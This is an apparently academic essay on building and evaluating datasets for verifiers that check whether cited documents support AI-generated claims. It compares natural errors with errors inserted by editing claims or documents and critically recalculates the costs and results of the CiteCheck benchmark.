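Suppose the builder labels all 1,085 flagged claims and a random 10% of the unflagged ones (892 claims). On average, 27 of the 892 are unsupported. Each has a weight of 10, so they represent 270 errors, and the estimated total is 900. The table compares the screen with verifier A, which makes similar mistakes, and verifier B, which works differently.

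| | Caught among 630 flagged errors | Caught among 27 unflagged errors | Detection rate, flagged errors only | Detection rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 630 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Verifier A | 536 | 9 | 85% | 70% |
| Verifier B | 410 | 24 | 65% | 72% |

On the flagged errors alone, A seems far better than B. With the weights, the 20-point lead disappears. (A sample with 27 unflagged errors is too small to show that B is actually better.)

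With the repair, each negative takes 3 labels, still well below 11. But the weighted negatives are less informative than the same number of equally weighted ones. As a common rule of thumb, examples with weights $w_i$ are equivalent to $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted ones, so the 657 negatives in the example are equivalent to about 243. Spending the same 1,977 labels on randomly chosen claims would yield about 178 negatives. The screen therefore helps a lot with collecting training examples (657 against 178) but only modestly with measuring a detection rate (243 against 178).

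Labeling too few unflagged claims can overstate the screen's detection rate. If only 1% of them (89 claims) are labeled, there is a 6% chance of finding no errors, and the estimated detection rate would then be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations of medical tests in which the usual corrections fail because there are few false negatives to work from.

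Annotators' false alarms can do even more damage. Suppose annotators catch 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 3% of supported ones, as in the earlier calculations. They would reject about 50 of the 892 unflagged claims, and about half of those rejections would be wrong. Because each rejection counts ten times, the screen's estimated detection rate would fall from 70% to 54%. A second, independent reading of every rejected claim would raise the estimate to 69%.

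Mixing flagged and unflagged claims in one queue and hiding the screen's verdict also helps. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this when people checked its automatic judge. A third of the claims in the mixed queue would be unsupported, compared with 3% in a queue of unflagged claims. That should reduce the tendency, found by Epping and colleagues, to miss rare targets.

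A builder whose verifier gives scores can sample claims by score instead of dividing them into flagged and unflagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with posts. Pinterest samples each post with a probability that rises with its risk score but is never zero, then weights the post by the inverse of that probability. At the same labeling budget, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by number of views alone.

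In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample much more heavily on high-risk posts. This made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. When the score was made less accurate, the margin widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed almost unbiased. An LLM's stated confidence can also guide the sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that badly calibrated confidence is still useful if it separates outputs with different error rates.

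### Whether provoked errors can stand in for natural ones

Inverse-probability weighting can't correct PsiloQA or HaluEval-Wild in the same way, because nobody knows the probability that an error from ordinary use would have entered either dataset. Where the model never received a passage, the probability of including a misreading of that passage is zero, so weighting can't account for such errors.

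A verifier's measured detection rate can differ greatly between provoked and natural errors. Suppose that 20% of a RAG system's natural errors are invented facts and 80% are misreadings, but that withholding the documents to provoke errors produces 95% inventions. A verifier that catches 95% of inventions and 60% of misreadings would score 93% on the provoked errors and 67% on the natural ones. A builder could correct for this by labeling each error's type and weighting the types by their natural shares, as long as the dataset has enough errors of every type. But estimating those shares requires natural errors, and collecting even 100 of them at an error rate of 9% takes about 1,100 labels.

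Belikova and Rykov class PsiloQA's errors as "semi-natural". They consider such errors useful for stress tests but warn against treating them as an unbiased sample. They seem to have become more cautious. Both worked on PsiloQA, and in 2025 its builders described its errors as natural because nobody had inserted them.

The argument for induced errors is still good. A model made these errors itself, so they are as fluent and plausible as real mistakes, and no editor has left traces in the text. If a verifier misses many of PsiloQA's wrong dates, it will probably miss wrong dates in a RAG answer too. A high score is weaker evidence that the verifier will do well in use, because the dataset may not contain the errors it would miss. Induced errors are therefore useful for training verifiers and finding their weaknesses, but not for estimating how many errors a verifier will catch in use.

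### Wikipedia revisions as pairs of documents

People sometimes change facts in documents for reasons unrelated to building a dataset. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C!*, used such changes in Wikipedia to build VitaminC. In one revision, an editor changed the population of Beaverton, Oregon, from 86,205 to 91,757 and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The claim that more than 90,000 people live there is a negative example when paired with the old sentence and a positive one when paired with the new.

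Schuster and colleagues started from about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to select the 305,000 edited sentences most likely to involve a change of fact. Annotators confirmed 35% of them. For each confirmed revision, they wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. This gives four pairs:

| | Old sentence | New sentence |
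|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Positive | Negative |
| Claim 2 | Negative | Positive |

In VitaminC, each claim and each sentence appears once with each label, so a model can't infer the label from either one alone. Because real revisions mostly concern figures and other facts that change often, annotators also edited sentences from the FEVER dataset by hand. VitaminC has 325,724 pairs from real revisions and 163,180 from these artificial ones.

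A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases when the evidence changed from supporting a claim to refuting it, or the reverse. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. The best model was right on 94% of the artificial pairs and 89% of the real ones. Real revisions may be harder, but the gap could also arise because only the real pairs include cases with not enough information.

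Annotators wrote the claims in VitaminC, so its negatives are not natural errors. They also never saw the factual revisions that the classifier ranked too low, which is a common problem with screening.

Since then, Wang and colleagues, Rykov and colleagues, and Niwa and colleagues have built benchmarks that take their claims from LLM output instead, so the errors are closer to those in the text that verifiers are used on. Xu and colleagues also start with claims from a real system, but they pair them with documents in which an LLM, rather than a Wikipedia editor, has changed the facts.

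## Changing the claim or changing the document

A builder can also make a negative example from a supported claim by changing either the claim (*claim modification*) or its document (*document modification*) until the document no longer supports the claim.

Take the carry-on half of the baggage answer, and suppose that the claim is "The carry-on limit is 5 kilograms per passenger." Suppose also that the cited passage reads "Carry-on bags may be up to 20 inches long. The limit is 5 kilograms per passenger. Staff weigh bags at the gate." A builder could turn this positive example into a negative one in several ways:

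| Method | Claim | Document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the claim | There is no 5-kilogram carry-on limit. | Unchanged | Contradicted |
| Swap a number in the claim | The carry-on limit is 7 kilograms per passenger. | Unchanged | Contradicted |
| Add a detail to the claim | The carry-on limit is 5 kilograms per passenger, and each extra kilogram costs $10. | Unchanged | Partly supported |
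| Use the wrong document | Unchanged | A passage about traveling with pets | Not mentioned |
| Delete the evidence | Unchanged | The passage without its second sentence | Not mentioned |
| Substitute a fact | Unchanged | The passage with a limit of 7 kilograms | Contradicted |
| Write a new document | Unchanged | A new passage about bag sizes and gate checks, with no weight limit | Not mentioned |

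Pairing a claim with the wrong document changes neither text. It belongs with claim modification here because the document stays genuine.

### Changing the claim

FEVER modified claims by hand, before LLMs could do the work. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them, swapping an entity for a similar one or making them more specific. Other annotators labeled the results without knowing which sentence a claim came from, so the label did not depend on what the first annotator had intended. Many annotators negated claims by just adding "not", which a verifier could learn to recognize without reading the evidence. SciTab (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took real claims about tables in scientific papers, used InstructGPT to write false versions and had people check them.

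A simple program can also swap names and numbers or insert a negation, and researchers trained early summary checkers on such edits. *MiniCheck* argues that these edits imitate the mistakes of older summarization models. As models improve, their errors change, and a verifier trained on a fixed list of error types may not recognize the new ones.

One response is to measure the errors first and then imitate them, as Qiu and colleagues did for the text half of their benchmark, HaluCheck. They took LLM-written descriptions whose individual statements had already been checked, and counted how often different kinds of names and figures appeared in the false statements. Numbers and dates appeared most often. They then chose three kinds of edit: attributing something to the wrong person or place, changing a number, and inventing a detail. LLMs made the edits at three levels of difficulty. One obvious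 edit turns an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian one formed in 1985, while a subtle one changes a song's 29 weeks on the charts to 28.

Three LLMs from different companies wrote the edits, and Qiu and colleagues kept an edit only if all three gave it a high score. People checked a sample and found about 98% of the text edits valid. But the verifier in this half of HaluCheck gets no document and has to judge the text against facts about the world. To turn the data into verification examples, a dataset builder would have to supply the original passage as the document.

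Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, do supply documents. They started with BBC news stories and Wikipedia articles and had LLMs write a summary of each. Three LLMs voted on whether the document supported each sentence of the summary, and sentences that failed went back for rewriting. An LLM then inserted one error at a time, using nine strategies in six categories:

| Category | How the LLM makes the error |
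|---|---|
| Predicate | Swap a relation, or report a prediction as a fact |
| Entity | Swap a name, or shorten a precise term until its meaning changes |
| Circumstance | Swap a time, place or similar detail |
| Reference | Swap a pronoun, or merge two sentences so that one subject gets both actions |
| Logical link | Reverse the order of two events, or cause and effect |
| Outside information | Add a plausible detail that the document lacks |

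Some of these edits are much closer to real mistakes than a swapped name. For example, "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew", and "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue". For each edit, the LLM analyzes the original sentence, makes the change, and then explains why the result is wrong. People agreed that the inserted error was valid in 95 of 100 sampled cases.

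The categories come from an earlier study of 2,250 machine-written summaries and covered about 99% of the errors in them. That figure does not measure how common each type of error is in the output of a current RAG system. Bai and colleagues made one edit per strategy for each summary, so the mix of errors reflects their list of strategies and later filtering.

The mix of error types affects a verifier's overall detection rate because some types are much harder to detect than others. On Bai and colleagues' test set, GPT-4o missed 18 of the 30 summaries with a reversed logical link but none of the 38 with added outside information. Overall, it flagged 236 of the 267 faulty summaries, or 88%. That rate would be 95% without the reversed links and about 67% if they made up half of the errors.

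### Pairing a claim with the wrong document

A document on a random subject makes an easy negative, since a verifier only has to detect that the subjects differ. *MiniCheck* creates harder negatives by cutting each news article into three chunks, having GPT-4 summarize each chunk in one sentence, and pairing each summary with the other two chunks.

This produces documents on the right subject that may or may not contain the facts, so someone still has to check the label. In one case, the summary said that delays to film releases could cost 2024's box office 500 million dollars. GPT-4 had written it from the second chunk of an article about the Hollywood strikes, but the first chunk estimated the losses at 400 to 600 million dollars, and the pair kept the label "supported". (That label is debatable, because the first chunk's estimate seems to concern 2023.)

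### Deleting or replacing the evidence

The simplest way to modify a document is to delete the sentences that support the claim. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion in REAL, a training method meant to make a verifier rely on the document instead of on knowledge from its own training.

REAL uses claims from FEVER, whose annotators had marked the evidence for them. It tests a verifier on each claim twice, first with the full text and then with the evidence removed. With the full text, the verifier should give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it should answer that there is not enough information. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Deng and colleagues remove the sentence that says so and leave the rest of the text unchanged.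 FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim but not always all of it, so Deng and colleagues used three LLMs to look for more and also removed the sentences that at least two of them chose.

Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences a verifier had cited and ran it again. The LLM Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, so it often gave the same verdict without the evidence it had cited. Training on full texts alone raised this figure to 89%, and REAL cut it to 1%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, and the model trained on full texts therefore had no examples where that was the right answer. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been legitimate, since a second piece of evidence can remain after the first deletion.

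Training with REAL can also lower accuracy when the full text is available. Accuracy on FEVER was nearly the same as after ordinary training (95.7% against 96.2%), but on a set of claims about climate it was 75% against 84%. A verifier that has seen many deletions may predict too often that evidence is missing.

Replacing the evidence in a document, rather than removing it, makes the document contradict the claim. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this to passages from two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name, date or number that answers the question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type from a list of 76,953. In a passage about the Virgin Mary's appearance at Lourdes in 1858, for example, it replaced Bernadette Soubirous with Kiyomori.

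Ju and colleagues want to train models to follow the passage, so "Kiyomori" becomes the correct answer. A builder of a verification dataset could instead keep the original answer as the claim. The edited passage doesn't support "The Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Bernadette Soubirous," so the pair is a negative example. Because the claim matches the historical accounts, a verifier that relies on its memory will wrongly label it as supported.

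A program that replaces words can't adjust the text around them. When "Amritsar" replaces "Chicago", the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. If the new name belongs to a woman, the passage may still refer to her as "he". The method worked for only 57% of the 174,640 questions, mostly because many answers are not names, dates or numbers. Since it replaces only these, it can't produce the overstatements and loose paraphrases common in natural errors.

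Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in an audit passed every check, but the checks were automatic and covered only such things as whether the new name was present and the old one gone. The audited passages all came from SQuAD. One of the paper's printed examples from TriviaQA still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, although the new answer is Sri Lanka. This may be a mistake in the table, but if the passage does read that way, it still supports the original claim.

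### Writing a document with one fact left out

An LLM can avoid awkward seams by writing the whole document. *MiniCheck* starts from a claim and has LLMs write one document that supports it and others that each lack something it needs. One of its claims, from Wikipedia, is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

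1. **Split the claim.** GPT-3.5 divides the claim into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Here, one fact is that more than 5,000 members of the caravan were staying at the stadium, and the other is that it has a capacity of 3,000.
2. **Expand each fact into two sentences.** GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support the fact together but not separately. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 spectators, and the other says that a renovation doubled its capacity.
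3. **Write the supporting document.** GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all the sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. The number 3,000 never appears, so a verifier has to work it out.
4. **Write the unsupporting documents.** GPT-4 writes another passage from the same sentences with one left out. Without the sentence about the renovation, the reader learns only that the stadium could hold 1,500 people.
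5. **Add shorter claims.** GPT-3.5 combines the atomic facts in every possible way, and each combination becomes a claim to pair with the documents.

In step 4, GPT-4 writes a new document rather than deleting a sentence from the finished one, so the supporting and unsupporting versions differ in wording throughout. Because GPT-4 writes both, its style alone shouldn't reveal the label.

GPT-4 also checks the results. In step 2, it tests whether each pair of sentences supports its fact, and 6% of the final pairs failed. In step 3, it only checks that the passage mentions every sentence, and about 5% of the passages failed. *MiniCheck* avoids asking GPT-4 directly whether the whole passage supports the whole claim, because that harder question would produce more labeling errors. In step 4, GPT-4 decides whether the missing fact still follows from the pair's remaining sentence and the claim's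 other facts. This check removed 53% of the documents, so leaving out a sentence removes the support only about half the time.

Step 5 multiplies the examples by turning a claim with $l$ atomic facts into $2^l-1$ combinations of those facts, including the full claim. The supporting document supports all of them. A document that lacks half the evidence for one fact fails to support the $2^{l-1}$ combinations that contain this fact but still supports the other $2^{l-1}-1$. A claim with two facts, like the one about the stadium, has four possible unsupporting documents. If two of them pass the check, they produce 4 negatives and 2 positives, and the supporting document adds 3 positives. The result is 44% negatives, close to the actual 42%.

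About 400 claims were enough to produce 7,000 training examples. The shorter claims also prevent a verifier from learning the label from the document alone, as in VitaminC. For example, the document without the renovation is a negative example for the claim about the stadium's capacity but a positive one for the claim about the number of people staying there.

*MiniCheck*'s second procedure starts from about 300 real news articles and uses the same chunks and one-sentence summaries as the wrong-document pairs. It deletes each sentence of a chunk in turn and uses GPT-4 to check which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support. The documents are real apart from the missing sentence, but an LLM wrote the claims.

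These examples are useful for training. *MiniCheck* tests its verifiers on ten human-labeled datasets with no deliberately inserted errors. Its best verifier had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 59.9% when trained without either kind of synthetic example. Either kind alone brought most of the improvement (72.7% with the examples based on news articles and 71.5% with those based on Wikipedia claims).

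### Which side should stay natural

The argument for editing documents goes roughly like this:

1. In use, a verifier checks claims that AI systems wrote.
2. Document modification leaves a claim exactly as the system wrote it.
3. A test with the kind of claims that a verifier meets in use is a realistic test.
4. So a test with edited documents is realistic.

The first premise is true for most uses of a verifier, but the second is true only if the builder starts with a system's output. Of the document-editing methods described so far, only Xu and colleagues' CITECHECK does this, taking its claims from a working RAG system. Deng and colleagues use claims that annotators wrote for FEVER, Ju and colleagues use quiz answers, and *MiniCheck* uses sentences from Wikipedia or summaries written for the purpose.

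The third premise is the weakest. In a natural error, the system makes a claim that doesn't fit a genuine document. In an edited example, the system's real claim was correct for the original document, and someone then changed the document so that the claim no longer fit.

Natural negatives contain claims from the distribution $P(c \mid \text{unsupported})$, but document modification takes claims from $P(c \mid \text{supported})$. The difference matters if the claims that systems get wrong differ from those they get right. If comparisons make up 10% of a system's supported claims but 40% of its unsupported ones, a test with edited documents will contain too few comparisons. As with provoked errors, a verifier that is weak on comparisons will score too high, even if each edited example is as hard as a natural error of the same type.

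The documents differ too. In the hologram error from CITECHECK, the passage was easy to misread because it contrasted holograms with photographs. Deleting a sentence from a passage that a system has understood correctly will rarely make the passage easy to misread in a particular way.

The objection is less convincing for other kinds of error. Systems often state something true from memory and cite a page that doesn't mention it, like the Facebook post about Bob Marley's museum. The claim looks like any correct claim, but the document lacks the fact, which is what deletion produces. Substitution resembles a citation to an outdated page. The label depends only on the claim and the document, not on which came first, so a verifier can learn to compare them from either kind of example, as *MiniCheck*'s results show.

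The argument for editing claims is that it keeps the document genuine and makes the claim depart from it, as happens with natural errors. The objection is that the editor decides how the claim departs from the document. It introduces errors according to its instructions, whereas a system makes them where the text is confusing or its memory interferes. *MiniCheck* excludes two well-known datasets, HaluEval and SummEdits, from its benchmark for this reason and calls their errors "unnatural".

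*MiniCheck* also trained a verifier on summaries into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. That verifier did worse than chance on held-out examples from *MiniCheck*'s own five-step procedure, which requires combining sentences. This result shows that these claim edits didn't teach that skill, but it doesn't show that they are useless for natural errors.

Some evidence suggests that edited claims are a reasonable substitute for natural errors. Across 14 models, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on their edited English texts and accuracy on natural errors. The correlation was only 0.17 for the records of AI agents at work. Even a high correlation means only that the models come out in a similar order, and they may still catch different shares of the errors in each set.

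Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier's accuracy can differ a lot between edited and natural errors. Their verifier, based on the LLM Qwen3-8B, had a balanced accuracy of 93% on their own test set but 81% on FRANK, a set of human-labeled summaries with natural errors. Training on the same kind of edits can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o, used without such training, also fell from 90% to 77%. Edited errors are probably easier for most models. Bai and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to discard test examples with doubtful labels, which may have removed some of the hard ones. But a version of *MiniCheck*'s verifier scored slightly higher on FRANK than on their test set (71% against 68%), so the gap isn't the same for every verifier.

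Neither side has to stay natural in every dataset. For missing evidence, editing the document seems the better choice, because the result looks much like the real thing. For misreadings and overstatements, editing the claim at least puts the mistake in the right place. Each method gives up something different:

| Method | What stays natural | What becomes artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Negating the claim or swapping a name or number | The document | The mistake and part of the claim's wording |
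| Inserting errors by type | The document | The mistake and how often each type occurs |
| Using the wrong document | Both texts | The link between them |
| Deleting the evidence | The claim and the remaining sentences | The gap in the document |
| Substituting a fact | The claim and most of the document | The new fact, which may clash with the rest of the text |
| Writing a new document | The claim | The whole document |

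## How CiteCheck edits documents, step by step

CiteCheck contains both natural and edited negatives. Xu and colleagues kept the natural ones mainly for testing. To produce negatives for training, they had an LLM edit the documents behind supported statements, and people checked the edits before they entered the dataset. (An unrelated 2026 framework, also called *CiteCheck*, checks whether references in scientific texts match real publications.)

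### Labeling the original statements

In the first annotation stage, annotators see a user's question, the system's answer, one statement from that answer and the documents cited for that statement. Passages that an LLM selected as most relevant appear in red. Annotators read these first and label the statement positive if they fully support it or negative if they contradict it. If the red passages do neither, annotators check the rest of the documents.

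This order saves reading time. It also means that an annotator who finds support in the red text has no reason to look for a contradiction elsewhere.

The first stage yielded 1,006 natural negatives. At an error rate of 9%, finding them would have taken about 11,200 labels. Some of these negatives may be closer to induced ones, because about 3% of the questions contain a premise that is false or hard to verify. For example, one question asks how Minamata disease is transmitted, but the disease is a form of mercury poisoning and is not infectious. The effect is probably small. If these questions produced 3% of the statements, they would account for at most a third of the natural negatives, and only if every one of those statements was unsupported.

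### Finding the evidence and editing it

The baggage statement, that a checked bag may weigh no more than 50 kilograms and that each passenger may carry on no more than 5, can serve to illustrate the editing. Suppose that the cited documents contain three relevant sentences:

- A: "A checked bag may weigh up to 50 kilograms."
- B: "Each passenger may take up to 5 kilograms into the cabin."
- C: "Gate staff check in a passenger's cabin luggage if it is over the 5-kilogram limit."

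Xu and colleagues use a single prompt to take the LLM through three steps:

1. The LLM lists every passage that directly supports something in the statement and notes what it supports. Here, A supports the limit for checked bags, and B and C both support the carry-on limit.
2. It groups the passages that support the same or related information. A forms one group, and B and C form another.
3. It chooses one group and edits the passages in it, once by changing a detail and once by deleting one.

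If the LLM chooses the second group, the results might look like this:

| Version | Sentence B | Sentence C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Each passenger may take up to 5 kilograms into the cabin. | Gate staff check in a passenger's cabin luggage if it is over the 5-kilogram limit. |
| Detail changed | Each child may take up to 5 kilograms into the cabin. | Gate staff check in a child's cabin luggage if it is over the 5-kilogram limit. |
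| Detail deleted | Each passenger may take luggage into the cabin. | Gate staff check in a passenger's cabin luggage if it is over the limit. |

CiteCheck groups sentences to prevent false labels. If the LLM changed only sentence B, sentence C would still give the 5-kilogram limit, and the statement would still be supported. Changing both in the same way also keeps the document consistent. Editing one group is enough to make the statement a negative example. The edited documents still support the 50-kilogram limit, so the statement is partly supported.

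The LLM may edit only the part of a passage that supports the statement. The edited passage must make sense both by itself and in context, and must not contradict the rest of the document. These rules address a problem with Ju and colleagues' word-replacing program, which changed Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois". The LLM also scores each edit from 1 to 10 for how well it reads.

CiteCheck deletes smaller pieces of text than Deng and colleagues' method, which removes whole sentences. In Xu and colleagues' example, the original sentence says that bad weather has delayed a project until March 15. The LLM is allowed to shorten the date to "March", but not to cut the sentence down to "Due to the weather", because that is not a complete sentence. With the shortened date, the document no longer supports a claim that the project starts on March 15, but it still gives the right month, so a verifier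 has to notice that the day is missing.

### No direct contradictions

When the LLM changes a detail, the new version must not directly conflict with the old one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the flagship edition of the Audi A7 has a higher top speed than the previous generation. The LLM may replace "flagship edition" with "luxury edition", so that the sentence is about a different version of the car. It must not say that the flagship edition is slower, which uses an opposite, or that it is not faster, which adds a negation.

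In the notation used earlier, the permitted edit gives $R \not\models c$ and $R \not\models \neg c$. The document no longer supports the claim that the flagship edition is faster, but it doesn't contradict it either.

Taken literally, the rule excludes more than opposites and negations. Changing the carry-on limit from 5 kilograms to 7, or the project's start from March 15 to April 20, would also conflict with the original, since both values can't be true. The LLM may have made some such edits anyway, because the prompt's examples of forbidden edits contain no numbers or dates. If it followed the rule, the document in nearly all of the edited negatives doesn't mention part or all of the claim. Few of these documents are completely irrelevant, because the LLM changes only the chosen group.

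The rule helps because a negation is easy to recognize, as the annotators' habit of adding "not" in FEVER showed, and because reversing a fact is more likely to conflict with the rest of the document than changing which version of a car it concerns. The disadvantage is that the edited training data probably contains few contradictions, although systems do contradict their sources, as in the hologram error.

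This gap needn't matter in principle, because a verifier that checks whether the document states every detail will reject both kinds of negative. But a model trained mostly on swapped and missing details might learn to look only for those. Separate detection rates for contradicted and unmentioned claims among the natural negatives would show whether this happened.

### Checking the edits

In the second annotation stage, annotators see the statement and the edited documents, with edits in green and deleted words crossed out. They first judge the quality of the edit. A document fails if it contradicts itself or if an edited passage doesn't read naturally, either alone or in context. Annotators also decide whether the edited documents support the statement, by the same standard as in the first stage. The marks save them from searching for the changes but may also influence their verdict.

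This stage produced 4,898 edited negatives. Some may share a statement, because the LLM edits each document in two ways, and Xu and colleagues' screenshots of the annotation screen show both versions of the same example. If both versions always passed, there would be only 2,449 different statements. A verifier probably learns less from two edits of one document than from edits of two unrelated documents.

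### How much the edits saved

Xu and colleagues paid $0.026 per sample for editing and $0.50 per human label, and they report a saving of 86%. The saving appears smaller when recalculated from their own counts. The table below, which is not in their paper, uses those counts to compare what they spent with the cost of finding all 5,904 negatives in ordinary output at an error rate of 9%.

| Item | Number | Cost (dollars) |
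|---|---|---|
| First-stage labels | about 11,200 | 5,589 |
| LLM edits | at least 4,898 | 127 |
| Second-stage labels | at least 4,898 | 2,449 |
| **Total with editing** | | **at least 8,165** |
| **Labels if every negative were natural** | about 65,600 | **32,800** |

The saving is therefore at most about 75%. It would be smaller if annotators rejected many edits, because they had to read those too; with 30% rejected, it would be 72%. The LLM's fee hardly affects the saving. Even if the LLM processed all 11,200 statements, as the red highlights suggest it may have, the fee would be only $291.

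The saving for the whole dataset can't be 86%, whatever the error rate. Natural negatives make up 17% of all the negatives and cost the same with or without the editing, so the saving would be only 83% even if the edits and their checks were free. Xu and colleagues may have meant the edited negatives alone. If about 68% of edits pass, each edited negative costs 86% less than the $5.56 for a natural one.

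A 75% saving is still large. More than two thirds of the $8,165 went on first-stage labels, which the project needed anyway because they supplied the supported statements for editing and the natural negatives for the test set.

### Training on edits, testing on natural errors

All of CiteCheck's test and development examples are unmodified, and Xu and colleagues use the edited negatives only for training. This is the best feature of the dataset. A poor edit can make the training less effective, but it can't make the test easier. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a verifier together with the benchmark that produced it, so a high score on edited documents might reflect only how well a verifier handles edits. A score on CiteCheck's test set at least concerns errors that a RAG system made by itself. (*HalluPeer* also tests verifiers trained on synthetic errors against natural ones.)

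The test set contains 500 of the 1,006 natural negatives and 500 positives. At most 506 natural negatives remain for development and training, so at least 90% of the training negatives come from edited documents.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models on this data, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The model reads the statement and the cited documents and answers yes or no to the question of whether the documents fully support the statement. Fine-tuning all of its weights would have been expensive, so they used LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction:

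$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Xu and colleagues set $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA then trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The table compares this model with two larger ones that were not trained on CiteCheck. Overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy because the test set is evenly split. The "at least" and "at most" entries are calculated from the other figures. For example, even if Llama had accepted every supported statement, it would have needed to reject 81.2% of the unsupported ones to reach 90.6% overall.

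| Model | Trained on CiteCheck | Detection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 39.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 71.6% | at most 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | at least 81.2% | 90.6% |

The small model's lead is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 90.6% is about 2 points with 1,000 test examples. But all three models date from 2024, so the scores of the two untrained ones are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

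Natural errors also helped determine which version of Llama to keep. Xu and colleagues made ten passes through the training data and kept the version that did best on the development set. If later passes had taught the model to recognize patterns left by the editing instead of missing support, its accuracy on the unmodified development examples would probably have fallen, and they would have chosen an earlier version. Someone building a dataset with only edited negatives can't make this check.

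### What the comparison leaves open

Xu and colleagues conclude that training data with LLM-edited negatives lets small models perform well. The result supports this on CiteCheck's own test set, but it doesn't establish that edited negatives are as good as natural ones, or that they taught the model a general ability to compare claims with documents.

To support the first of these conclusions, Xu and colleagues needed to compare their model with one trained on natural negatives, which they didn't do. A comparison at equal cost would have been feasible. Editing and checking 4,898 documents costs at least $2,576, enough to collect about 460 natural negatives at an error rate of 9%. They had about that many outside the test set, although training on them would have left almost none for development. If a model trained on 460 natural negatives had also reached 90%, the editing would have brought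 no improvement.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared synthetic and real errors as training data for verifiers of news summaries. They made some synthetic errors with a program that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or inserted negations. For others, they took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, assuming it would contain more errors than the best one. Verifiers trained on either kind of synthetic error did poorly on the errors of real summarization models. Verifiers trained on real errors, with the wrong words marked by people, did better.

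The synthetic errors didn't resemble the real ones. In very short summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors that Goyal and Durrett examined were information that wasn't in the article. In longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors came from mixing up information that was in the article. Natural training data had limits too, since verifiers trained on errors from the BBC summaries didn't generalize to the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. CiteCheck's edits are much more careful than these program-made errors, and they change the documents, so they could well work better. But the study gives good reason to think that natural training errors might have made a difference.

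Testing the second conclusion requires another test set, because CiteCheck's training and test examples share the same instructions and procedure for labeling statements. A model trained on CiteCheck learns how to compare texts, but it also learns how strict these annotators are. The untrained models could infer that strictness only from the words "fully supported".

DeepSeek-v3's results do look like those of a lenient judge. It missed most of the unsupported statements but wrongly rejected only 0.6% of the supported ones. A standard model from psychology gives a rough idea of how much leniency alone could explain. Suppose that the LLM forms an impression of how badly the document fails to support a statement, and that it flags the statement if this impression is above some threshold. Suppose also that the impressions follow a normal curve for the supported statements and another, equally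 wide, for the unsupported ones. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.394) - \Phi^{-1}(0.006) \approx -0.27 + 2.51 = 2.24,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the threshold halfway between the curves, balanced accuracy would be $\Phi(d'/2)$, or about 87%.

DeepSeek-v3 could perhaps have gone from 69% to 87% by being stricter, without reading any more accurately, which would close most of the gap to Llama. The estimate is uncertain because the 0.6% represents only 3 of 500 statements. Allowing for chance in that figure gives a range of about 82% to 92%, and real impressions may not follow normal curves. Even so, DeepSeek-v3 has plenty of room to become stricter, because it almost never rejects a supported statement.

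Some direct evidence suggests that LLM judges are lenient about whether sources support a claim. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers to judge 80 claims from AI-written scientific reports, accepting a claim only if the cited sources supported every aspect of it. The researchers agreed with an LLM judge on 69% of the claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the LLM accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. That is only about 21 cases, and some of the disagreement came from claims by one system that the researchers found confusing.

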